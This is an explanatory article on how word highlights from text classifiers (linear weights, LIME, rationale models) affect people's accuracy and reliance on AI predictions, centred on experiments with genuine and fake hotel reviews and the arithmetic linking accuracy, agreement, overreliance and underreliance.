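# Highlighted words in text classification decisions and their effect on human accuracy and agreement with AI

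## What highlighted words show and how their effect is measured

A text classifier is a program that gives a document one label from a fixed list. It may sort hotel reviews into genuine and deceptive, or film reviews into positive and negative. When a person makes the final decision, the software often highlights the words that most influenced its prediction, on the theory that seeing them lets the reader tell whether the prediction is right. The highlights come from feature attribution, a method that gives every word in the text a number for its influence on that prediction. Experiments since the late 2010s have tested whether highlights help readers in this way, and the results conflict.

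An invented review of two sentences will serve as an example. An experiment can put it before a reader in four ways.

| Version | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Plain | My husband and I loved this hotel. The bathroom was small, but the location was perfect. |
| With highlights | **My husband** and I loved this hotel. The **bathroom** was **small**, but the location was perfect. |
| With a predicted label | Prediction: deceptive. My husband and I loved this hotel. The bathroom was small, but the location was perfect. |
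| With both | Prediction: deceptive. **My husband** and I loved this hotel. The **bathroom** was **small**, but the location was perfect. |

The predicted label is the category the machine assigns to a given text. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested all four versions on online workers, using genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and fake ones that other online workers had written for an earlier study.

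### How a classifier produces a highlight

The classifier in that experiment was linear, which is the easiest kind to explain. It ignores word order and treats a review as a "bag of words", a record of which words occur in it. In training, the program works through reviews whose labels are already known and settles on a weight for each word. To judge a new review it adds the weights up:

score = b + v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

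Here x is how often a word occurs (or whether it occurs), v is its weight, and b is a constant. The classifier labels a text "deceptive" if the score is above zero and "genuine" if it is below zero.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "my" has a weight of +0.9, "husband" +0.7 and "I" +0.4, while "small" has −0.6, "bathroom" −0.5 and "location" −0.4. If b and all the other weights are zero, the score is +0.5 and the predicted label is "deceptive". The four weights furthest from zero belong to "my", "husband", "small" and "bathroom", so those words are highlighted, even though "small" and "bathroom" count against the predicted label. In a long review, the many words that aren't highlighted can together outweigh the highlighted ones, even if each has little weight.

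Lai and Tan highlighted the ten words with the largest weights, regardless of sign. One version used a single colour, and the other, a heatmap, used darker blue for words with larger weights. They chose these unsigned highlights because showing the sign would have revealed the predicted label. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used signed highlights, which also show which label each word favours, in three grades of strength.

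A linear classifier's highlights come directly from the word weights it adds up to reach its answer. A neural network has no such list of weights, so a method such as LIME has to estimate one for each text. The highlighted words may then look like good reasons to a human reader (plausibility) without reflecting what the model used (faithfulness).

### Accuracy, agreement and the right comparison

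Human accuracy is the share of texts on which the person's final answer is correct. Agreement is the share on which that answer matches the AI's predicted label, whether or not the label is right. Lai and Tan, like some later papers, call agreement "trust", although it is calculated from people's answers without asking about their attitudes.

Overreliance means following the machine when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) call these errors "overtrust" and "undertrust". They are two cells of a four-cell grid that shows whether the machine is right and whether the person agrees with it.

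Measuring the effect of highlights requires a comparison group that receives the same advice without them. In Lai and Tan's experiment, readers with no help judged 51.1% of the reviews correctly, which is about chance. Readers who saw only a predicted label reached 61.9%, and those who saw the label with a heatmap reached 72.5%. The label therefore accounts for 10.8 points of the 21.4-point gain, and the highlights account for the other 10.6. Those 10.6 points may not all come from the choice of words, since a heatmap over randomly picked words also raised agreement. An experiment that compares highlighted advice only with no help cannot separate the effect of the highlights from that of the label.

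A harder standard is complementary performance, which means that a person with the machine is more accurate than either the person or the machine alone. The classifier in the hotel experiment was right on 87% of the test reviews, so a reader who copied its answers would have been more accurate than the average reader in every group. Liu and colleagues report that on tasks people find difficult, help from the machine usually improves on unaided judgement, but the pair seldom does better than the machine alone.

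### Two identities for two-label tasks

When there are only two labels, accuracy and agreement are related algebraically. Let a be the machine's accuracy, c the share of its right answers that the person follows, and w the share of its wrong answers that the person follows. Overreliance is then w, and underreliance is 1 − c.

On the texts where the machine is right, the person is correct exactly when following it. Those texts contribute a·c to human accuracy. On the remaining texts, a share of 1 − a, the person is correct exactly when rejecting the machine, because anyone who turns down the wrong one of two labels has the right one left. They contribute (1 − a)(1 − w). Agreement counts the followed answers in both groups of texts. Hence:

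human accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)(1 − w)

agreement = a·c + (1 − a)·w

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the same bookkeeping in a different notation.

Now suppose that highlights make people more willing to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong, so that c and w both rise by 10 percentage points, but people don't get any better at spotting errors. The starting values below, c = 70% and w = 60%, are arbitrary. Any other values that leave room for a 10-point rise would give the same changes.

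| Machine accuracy | Human accuracy before | Human accuracy after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 66.1% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 78.7% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

With a machine that is right 87% of the time, human accuracy rises by 7.4 points, because people gain 8.7 points where the machine is right and lose 1.3 where it is wrong. With a machine that is right half the time, accuracy does not change. The change equals (2a − 1) times the rise in c and w, so accuracy falls if the machine is right less than half the time. The same highlights with the same effect on behaviour can therefore appear to succeed in one experiment and fail in another, depending on how accurate the classifier was on the texts the experimenters chose.

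The identities can also be solved for c and w, given the machine's accuracy, human accuracy and agreement. Schoeffer and colleagues offer an open-source tool that does equivalent calculations. For the group shown both the label and the heatmap, Lai and Tan report 72.5% accuracy and 78.7% agreement. With a = 87%, c is about 79% and w is about 74%. Readers therefore accepted wrong labels almost as often as right ones, which the 72.5% accuracy alone does not show. This is consistent with Lai and Tan's own breakdown, in which the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant for this group.

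Recent experiments often report results separately for right and wrong AI advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations rather than highlights and found that they raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The study detected no difference between the effect of explanations on following right advice and their effect on following wrong advice, so it warns against concluding from the overall gain that explanations made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

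Neither agreement nor accuracy is a sufficient guide on its own. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a machine that is right on seven decisions out of ten and a person who follows it on seven. The person scores 100% if those are the seven right answers, but only 40% if they include all three wrong ones. They also imagine two aids that each raise the person's accuracy with this machine from 50% to 60%, and so would look equal if only accuracy were reported. With one aid, agreement falls to 30% and the person follows none of the wrong answers, while with the other, agreement rises to 90% and the person follows all of them.

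A reader is more accurate than the machine only if the errors they correct, (1 − a)(1 − w), outnumber the right answers they reject, a(1 − c). If the machine is 87% accurate, a reader who rejects one in ten of its right answers has to catch about two thirds of its wrong ones to match its accuracy. A reader who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so that c equals w, can at best match a machine that is better than chance, and only by never disagreeing with it.

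All of this depends on there being two labels. When the task is to guess someone's profession from a short biography, a reader may rightly reject "surgeon" and then wrongly choose "dentist". The formula for accuracy needs another factor, r, for the share of rejected errors that the reader replaces with the right label:

human accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)(1 − w)·r

The formula for agreement stays the same. When defining their measures, Liu and colleagues caution that the share of cases in which people follow the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones equals human accuracy only when a task has two labels.

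### Measures that need a first answer

The measures c and w cannot distinguish a reader who changed their mind because of a right answer from one who had thought the same all along. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for two answers to each text. The participant reads the plain review and decides, then sees the advice and may revise. They exclude cases in which the machine confirms the first answer, since nobody can tell whether the participant was relying on the machine or on their own judgement. Two ratios summarise the remaining cases, in which the machine disagrees with the first answer.

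Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the texts on which the first answer was wrong and the machine was right. It is the share of these on which the person ends up with the right answer:

RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the texts on which the first answer was right and the machine was wrong. It is the share of these on which the person holds to the right answer:

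RSR = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. If people never abandon an answer that the machine has confirmed, then c = h + (1 − h)·RAIR, where h is the share of first answers that were correct among the texts with right advice. With h at 55% and RAIR at only 30%, c is still about 69%, mostly because many first answers already matched the advice.

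An aid can move the two ratios in opposite directions, so reporting only one would miss part of its effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing similar examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations and lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

Schemmer and colleagues applied their measures to the hotel reviews, comparing the same predicted label with and without LIME highlights. Their analysis covered 199 participants, each of whom judged 16 reviews. The classifier was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. By the arithmetic above, participants could therefore gain nothing by following it more often indiscriminately. With highlights, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while RSR did not change significantly (71.9% to 69.5%). The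 researchers conclude that highlights reduced underreliance without a general increase in reliance.

That may be right, but the evidence is thin. The result for RAIR is at the conventional threshold for significance, and failing to detect a fall in RSR does not show that there was none. Each participant saw eight right and eight wrong predictions, and first answers were only slightly better than chance, so each ratio is based on roughly four reviews per participant. Participants with highlights improved on their first answers by 2.5 points, while the others lost 1.6, a significant difference. But the highlight group had started lower, and final accuracy (56.3% against 53.9%) did not differ significantly between the groups.

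Asking people for a first answer also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people in many workplaces see the machine's recommendation together with the case and never form a separate opinion first. Someone who has just committed to an answer may also cling to it. For these reasons, they prefer showing the text and advice together, as Lai and Tan did in their experiment. RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated with this design because there is no first answer to compare with the final one.

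### What current studies measure

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who receive advice from a machine. In 20 of them, participants gave a first answer and could then revise it. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and eight underreliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine relative self-reliance (RSR), measures that date only from 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses both measures in a study of genuine and deceptive reviews, and one of its conditions includes LIME explanations.

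These counts overstate how settled the field is. Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switches of answer, so the 22 they included were already concerned with appropriate reliance. Even among these, "overreliance" can refer to different quantities. Suppose a person's first answer is wrong, the machine gives the same wrong answer, and the person keeps it. Under what the review calls the traditional view, this is overreliance, but Schemmer and colleagues' scheme excludes it because the advice changed nothing. The denominators also vary. The review's own formula divides overreliance by the number of initial disagreements, whereas w divides by the number of wrong predictions. Overreliance figures of 30% in one paper and 40% in another may therefore not be comparable.

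Most of the 22 studies also asked participants how they felt about the system, such as whether they trusted it, felt confident or found it useful. These ratings are a poor substitute for measuring how participants answered. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425). Self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

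## From annotators' marks to machine highlights, 2007–2018

At first, people highlighted text so that a classifier could learn from the marks. A training review normally comes with only a label, and the training program has to work out from many labelled reviews which words were responsible. Someone who has just read and labelled a review already has a good idea which words those are. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, therefore asked annotators to mark the evidence for each label, and called the marked phrases rationales.

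Their guidelines told annotators to highlight the words that would persuade someone to see the film, or not to see it, without combing the text for every last one. One of the researchers marked 1,800 film reviews, with eight or nine marks in a typical review. For each mark, the program made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. Training then pushed the classifier to be surer of the original than of the copy. For a positive review the rule was:

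score(review) − score(copy without one marked phrase) ≥ µ

Here µ is a margin that the researchers tuned. For a negative review the signs are reversed. Training allowed violations of the rule but penalized them. With 1,600 training reviews, the marks raised accuracy on a separate test set from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marks on only half of the training reviews gave 91.7%. Marking evidence took most annotators about twice as long as labelling alone.

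Different people marked different words. Zaidan and colleagues compared four annotators in pairs and found that between 40% and 80% of one annotator's marks overlapped with the other's. Occasionally one annotator marked a phrase as evidence that a review was positive while another marked part of the same phrase as evidence that it was negative, as when a reviewer wrote that a film came together "even with its numerous flaws". *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) treated the choice of marks as partly random and modeled it for each annotator. A machine's highlights can therefore differ from one person's marks without being wrong.

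The marks also left out much that a classifier needs. A classifier trained only on the marked phrases did worse than one trained on the text with those phrases removed. People seem to need less of the text. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), online workers who saw only the passages that human annotators had marked labelled the texts accurately and confidently.

### A model that selects words before it predicts

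*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) trained a neural network, without annotators' marks, to select the words that served as evidence for its predictions. These words were now meant to help people who had to check predictions in fields such as medicine.

Their model has two parts. A generator reads the whole text and selects some of its words, and an encoder receives only those words and predicts from them. Training reduces a cost with three terms:

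cost = (prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of places where a selection starts or stops)

The first term is large when the selection omits something the encoder needs. The second keeps selections short, and the third favours whole phrases over scattered words. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight given to brevity and continuity. Since each word is either selected or not, training cannot adjust a selection in small steps. Instead, it samples several selections, calculates the total of the three terms for each, and makes those with lower totals more likely.

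Lei and colleagues tried this on beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, so a model could have predicted the appearance rating from praise of the smell. To discourage that, the researchers trained the model on reviews in which the ratings diverged. They tested it on about 1,000 reviews in which each sentence was labeled by subject. Of the words the model selected for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. A network with attention, which combines words using learned weights, reached 80.6% for appearance, 88.4% for smell and 65.3% for palate.

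A word can come from the right sentence and still be a poor reason for a rating, and Lei and colleagues did not test the selections on readers. Their encoder uses only the selected words, but it is less clear why the generator selected them, because the generator reads the full text.

### LIME on a five-word review

The select-then-predict method requires a model designed around it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which works with any classifier that returns a score for a text. LIME measures how the score changes when words are removed, without using the classifier's internal workings. Later experiments could therefore use it to get highlights from large neural networks such as BERT.

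A classifier might label the review "Great cast but dull story" as "negative" with a probability of 0.80. LIME first makes copies of the review, deleting varying numbers of randomly chosen words. It then runs the classifier on every copy and records the score.

Next, each copy gets a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), that is larger the closer the copy is to the original. D is the distance between the two texts, and σ controls how fast the weight falls as D grows. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance. If a copy keeps m of these five words, that distance is 1 − √(m/5). The table uses σ = 0.25 and invented scores.

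| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "negative" | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Great cast but dull story | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| cast but dull story | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Great cast but story | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Great cast dull | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Great but | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| cast story | 0.50 | 0.12 |

LIME now fits a small linear formula to these scores, in which the heavier rows count for more. The user sets a limit on the number of words in the formula, here two. A selection step picks "dull" and "Great", and weighted least squares gives their coefficients:

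estimated probability = 0.31 + 0.66 (if "dull" is present) − 0.19 (if "Great" is present)

The software would then highlight "dull" as evidence for the predicted label and "Great" as weaker evidence against it. With equal weights for all six rows, the coefficients would have been 0.62 for "dull" and −0.28 for "Great". The closeness weights bring them nearer to the effect of deleting each word from the original review. Deleting "dull" lowers the score by 0.70, and deleting "Great" raises it by 0.15.

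The formula is still an approximation. It gives 0.31 for "cast story", while the classifier gave 0.50. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier behaves irregularly even close to the original text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. A real run uses thousands of copies, but LIME generates them at random, so a second run can produce somewhat different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

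### What highlights were expected to do

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the purpose of machine highlights with a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. The software marks sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can use medical knowledge to judge whether these are good reasons, then accept or reject the prediction.

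Their best example of a highlight exposing a fault comes from a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME's top words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Readers don't need to know machine learning to see that these words have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were atheist.

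The first tests with people used this case. Online workers compared the faulty classifier with one trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words. The cleaned classifier scored lower on the original test posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but higher on religious and atheist websites (69.0% against 57.3%). Workers saw six posts, each explained with up to six words, and were good at picking the cleaned version. In a second experiment, workers crossed out words that seemed irrelevant, and classifiers retrained without those words became more accurate on the websites.

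These are real successes, but people in both experiments judged a classifier as a whole from several examples, rather than deciding whether a particular prediction was right. The first experiment also compared ways of producing and choosing explanations, but had no group that picked a classifier without explanations.

*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) later tested the same kind of choice, with weaker results. Workers saw the highlights of a well-trained and a poorly trained network on the same product review and were asked which network was more reasonable. None of the seven methods tested did significantly better than randomly chosen words. When two explanations were about equally good, people tended to prefer the one with more fragments, and some marked down fragments that began or ended awkwardly.

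### Guessing the model's output

In another kind of test, people predict a model's output. The idea, usually called simulatability, is that someone who understands a model should be able to do this. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) showed online workers a text with ten or twenty highlighted words and asked them to predict a neural network classifier's output, whether or not it was correct. The study had 445 workers for film reviews from the collection that Zaidan and colleagues had marked, and 406 for the newsgroup posts.

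| How the highlighted words were chosen | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME with 500 copies | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| LIME with 5,000 copies | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Gradient of the output | 85.1% | 79.0% |

The gradient method calculates how much a tiny change in each word's input would change the output. All four methods beat random words by a wide margin, and the gap was widest where the classifier was wrong. When it had classified a positive film review as negative, 35.5% of guesses were correct with ten random words, compared with 78.1% with ten words from the one-at-a-time method.

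Highlights did not help workers guess the classifier's label when the classifier had learned something no reader would expect. It labeled one negative review "positive" partly because it associated the words "quentin" and "clint" with praise, and most workers guessed "negative". The highlights may have been faithful to the network, but they did not look like reasons for its label.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, argue that in tests like Nguyen's, the explanation can give the answer away. If "terrific" and "brilliant" are marked, a reader can guess "positive" without learning anything about how the model treats other texts. In their own tests, students never saw an explanation of the prediction they had to guess. In the first version, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16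 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the second version, students saw an input and the model's prediction, and had to predict its output on an altered copy, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. The model's right and wrong predictions were equally common, so knowing the true label didn't help.

LIME, shown as a list of five words with their weights, improved the accuracy of students' predictions on film reviews by only 0.99 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 9.6 points either way. None of the five methods tested had a significant effect on text. On tables of personal data used to predict income, LIME significantly raised accuracy, by 11.25 points. With only 32 students and 2,166 responses spread over ten conditions, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit for text. The task also relied heavily on memory, since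 students could not look back at the examples while predicting.

A list of weighted words can fail to show which changes to a text would reverse the model's decision. In one case, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME's explanation listed five words, all with weights below 0.04, so it gave no indication that these replacements would matter.

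Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. On text, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.78 out of 7. But Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better after seeing explanations they rated higher. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake reviews, a large majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively, although a few valued it for quick reading.

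### Why good guessers may still make poor decisions

Guessing tests do not measure whether people know when to distrust a model. The argument for using them is that people who can anticipate a model may also have this ability, which is possible. But when a model mislabels a text that has two possible labels, the correct guess is the wrong label for the text. In Nguyen's experiment, the 78.1% of guesses that matched the classifier's false "negative" counted as correct, but they would all have been errors if participants had been judging the reviews themselves.

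Someone who always guessed the model's answer correctly and gave that guess as their own decision would be exactly as accurate as the model. A better reader might also see when the model was mistaken, but the guess alone would not reveal this. In practice the software usually displays the predicted label anyway, so the reader's remaining task is to judge whether it is right.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested both abilities. Scores ran from −1, for confident wrong answers, to +1, for confident right ones. In the guessing task, people saw three fragments from a text that the network had classified with high confidence. LIME had the best scores, 0.69 on product reviews and 0.70 on scientific abstracts, while random words scored 0.06 and 0.07. LIME still scored 0.64 on both when the network was wrong, so the fragments it chose were convincing evidence for the wrong label.

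In the other task, people had to give the true label for texts the network had classified with low confidence. They saw the predicted label, the probabilities, and fragments for and against, but not the full text. LIME's scores fell to 0.02 and −0.02, no better than random words. On product reviews it scored 0.50 where the network was right and −0.45 where it was wrong, roughly as expected if people mostly went along with the prediction. LIME, the best method in the guessing task, therefore gave no detectable help in this one, though the two tasks are not cleanly comparable because they used different texts and displayed different information.

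Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, based on two online experiments and a study in which participants thought aloud. Neither results on artificial tasks, such as predicting the AI's answer from its explanation, nor ratings of trust and preference predicted results on actual decisions.

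Guessing tests remain in use. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) had people classify 20 texts from each of two collections unaided and then predict the model's output with an explanation. Some researchers now replace the human guesser with a program. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a second model to predict the first one's answers, to estimate how useful the first model's explanations would be to people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cautions that a language model in this role can bypass the explanation, in which case a correct guess is weak evidence of the explanation's value, even for guessing.

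## Deceptive hotel reviews and the first large experiment, 2019

To test how highlights affect decisions, researchers need texts with known labels and a task that people find hard. Lai and Tan used a collection of hotel reviews that met both requirements, half of them fake. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) ​collected the first part, 400 genuine and 400 fake positive reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, for *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2013) added negative reviews by a similar method in *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam*, bringing the total to 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews.

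### How the reviews got their labels

Ott and colleagues bought the invented reviews on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They gave each writer the name and website of one hotel. They asked the writer to imagine working in its marketing department, for a boss who wanted a fake customer review that sounded realistic and praised the hotel. Writers earned one dollar, had up to 30 minutes, and could submit only one review. On average they took eight minutes and wrote 116 words.

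The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, which had 6,977 reviews of the same hotels. The researchers dropped non-English reviews, very short ones and those with fewer than five stars. They also dropped 1,607 reviews by people who had never posted before, because these are more likely to be fake. They then selected 400 of the remaining 2,124 with lengths similar to those of the invented reviews.

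Ott and colleagues know that the invented reviews are fake because they paid for them, but they can only presume that the TripAdvisor reviews are honest. The fake reviews also all come from paid workers who wrote from a hotel's website. A classifier can therefore score well by learning how these workers differ from regular TripAdvisor users, which may not be how dishonest reviewers differ from honest ones elsewhere. The same approach later reached only 68% accuracy on Yelp reviews. Lai and Tan add that if a fraudster copied a genuine review word for word, nobody could tell the two apart from the text.

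Within the collection, though, a simple program can find differences between genuine and invented reviews. Invented reviews tend to contain less concrete language and less detail about where things are, so words such as "bathroom" and "location" can count as evidence that a review is genuine. One invented review begins "My husband and I stayed at the James Chicago Hotel for our anniversary".

People are much worse than programs at spotting fake hotel reviews. Ott and colleagues first tried online workers as judges, but some seemed to be answering at random to save time. Three student volunteers then judged 160 reviews each and got 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% right. Only the first score was significantly better than chance. All three students called too many reviews genuine, and the second recognized 95% of the genuine reviews but fewer than one in five of the fakes. The students agreed with one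 another only slightly more often than expected by chance.

### Eighty readers for each display

Lai and Tan trained a linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier, on 80% of the 1,600 reviews. They kept the other 320 for testing, and the classifier labelled 87% of those correctly. They recruited 80 workers, again from Mechanical Turk, for each version of the display. Each worker judged 20 of the test reviews, so every review received five judgements per version. Workers first practised on three reviews in the same display and learned the right answer after each one.

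Workers earned a dollar plus two cents for each correct answer. Copying the classifier's answers would have earned a bonus of about 35 cents, and guessing about 20 cents, so workers had little financial reason to study the highlights closely.

| What readers saw | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review with highlights, no label | slightly higher |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews, one of each kind | 69.7% |
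| Predicted label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the machine is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Classifier alone | 87% |

Without the label, both kinds of highlight gave a small but significant improvement over the plain review. The heatmap, with its graded shades, did not do detectably better than a single colour. Some of the improvement may have come from the practice reviews. One was a fake that used the word "my" many times, with each use highlighted, and a participant reported looking for the same pattern in later reviews. Lai and Tan suspect that highlights alone might not have helped without this practice, and suggest tutorials to explain what the important words mean.

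Readers improved much more when they saw the classifier's label, and more again when a heatmap or a statement of the classifier's accuracy accompanied it. The heatmap made them nearly as accurate as the statement did. Lai and Tan regard this as a point in favour of highlights, because they think that showing a label improves accuracy but reduces people's control over the decision, and that a statement of high accuracy influences people more than a heatmap does. Readers may have examined the highlighted words and judged the evidence for themselves, which would leave them more in control, or the coloured words may simply have made the label more convincing.

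### Highlights on random words

To separate these possibilities, Lai and Tan showed another group the predicted label with a heatmap that highlighted the same number of words as the real one, but chosen at random. Readers in this group followed the label on 73.4% of reviews, compared with 78.7% for readers with the real heatmap. The difference was highly significant (p < 0.001). Random highlights also produced a highly significant increase over the label alone.

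The identities for two-label tasks can be used to estimate how much of the effect random highlights can produce. The estimates in this paragraph and the next are calculated from the published averages, and Lai and Tan do not report them. In every group that saw a label, readers followed right labels more often than wrong ones. Combined with the label-only group's accuracy of 61.9%, this means that group's agreement was at most about 66%. Random highlights therefore raised agreement by at least 7 percentage points and real highlights by at least 12.6. Random highlights produced more than half of the increase that real highlights did.

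The result for accuracy is similar. Readers shown the random heatmap agreed with the AI on 73.4% of the reviews, so they must have judged at least 67.3% correctly. Adding the real heatmap to the label raised accuracy by 10.6 points, and at most about half of that gain can be due to which words were highlighted.

Lai and Tan conclude from the gap between real and random highlights that the real ones gave readers useful information, beyond a placebo effect. The gap shows that readers responded to which words were highlighted, but they might have done so because "husband" and "bathroom" look more like reasons than random words do. If so, the real highlights would also make wrong labels more convincing.

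A further experiment suggests that a stated accuracy can influence readers even when they don't evaluate what it means. Lai and Tan told some groups that the classifier's accuracy was 70%, 60% or 50%, although its predictions were the same as before. Readers who were told 50%, which is no better than chance, still followed the label more often than readers who were told nothing about accuracy. When the researchers added that 50% meant the machine was "correct 5 out of 10 times", readers' agreement with the label and their own accuracy fell to about the level of the group that was told nothing.

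### What readers did with wrong labels

If highlights help readers evaluate a prediction, readers should follow right labels clearly more often than wrong ones. In the earlier calculation for the heatmap group, the difference was only five or six percentage points. The next table compares that group with the group that saw only the label. For the label-only group, the identities and the order of the two rates give a range for how often readers followed right labels and an upper limit for how often they followed wrong ones.

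| Calculated share of labels followed | Label only | Label and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| When the label was right | 56–66% | about 79% |
| When the label was wrong | at most 66% | about 74% |

The heatmap therefore reduced underreliance, as readers followed right labels at least 13 points more often, but it also increased overreliance, as they followed wrong labels at least 8 points more often. The figures don't show whether the gap between how often readers followed right and wrong labels grew or shrank, because they don't establish that gap for the label-only group.

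Lai and Tan also compared how often readers followed right and wrong labels. Readers followed right labels more often in all five groups that saw a label, but the difference was statistically significant only with the stated accuracy and, oddly, with random highlights. Readers who saw the real heatmap may still have had some ability to spot errors. Only about 208 of their 1,600 judgements concerned wrong labels, or two or three per reader, so the test could easily have missed a difference of five or six points. The results also do not show that random highlights are better than the real heatmap for spotting errors, since Lai and Tan did not find a significant difference between the two groups' margins.

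A person who did not read the reviews, but followed the label on a randomly chosen 78.7% of them and rejected it on the rest, would be right 71.2% of the time on average. The readers with the heatmap were right 72.5% of the time. How often they followed a good classifier can thus explain nearly all of their accuracy, leaving only 1.3 points for knowing when to follow it.

People made fewer mistakes with highlights. Following the classifier more often was sensible, because it was right on 87% of the reviews and people on their own were right on about half. But the result is weak evidence that highlights let people check a prediction, which is the usual argument for them. If the classifier had been right only half the time and readers had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 53%.

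Lai and Tan caution against generalizing from a task in which the machine is so much better than people. They note that most participants had read online reviews before and may have had false beliefs about what fakes look like. Participants in the heatmap group who said the hints were useful were significantly more accurate than those who said they weren't. Since accuracy in this task rose with agreement with the machine, those who found the hints useful may simply have followed its label more.

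### A classifier that is right half the time

Schemmer and colleagues used a pool of 32 reviews from the same collection, chosen so that the classifier was right about half of the genuine reviews and half of the deceptive ones. Following the classifier more often therefore could not raise accuracy by itself. Each participant judged 16 of the reviews, half positive and half negative. The participants came from Prolific, another website for recruiting study participants, and received €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct answer. They practised on two reviews with feedback but did not learn how accurate the classifier was.

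The experiment's two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), are easier to compare if both are expressed as how often people switched to the AI's answer when it contradicted their first one. That rate is RAIR when the AI's advice was right and 100% minus RSR when it was wrong.

| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
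| Label only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 points |
| Label and highlights | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 points |

People who saw only the label switched to it about equally often whether it was right or wrong, while those who also saw highlights switched noticeably more often when it was right. This kind of selective reliance could not be established from Lai and Tan's averages. It is the best evidence from the hotel reviews that highlights can help people judge a prediction, but it is not strong, because each of the four rates has a standard error of about 3 points.

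Schemmer and colleagues suggest that highlights taught participants something about the task. Someone who did not know that a certain word was typical of fake reviews could learn this from the highlights and then judge whether it made sense. The researchers did not test this directly, and they propose that future studies measure how well people do alone before and after working with the AI.

They did test two other possible routes, trust and confidence. Participants rated their trust in the machine at 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them, so highlights had no apparent effect on trust. Participants who trusted the machine more corrected more of their errors after right advice, but also gave up more of their right answers after wrong advice.

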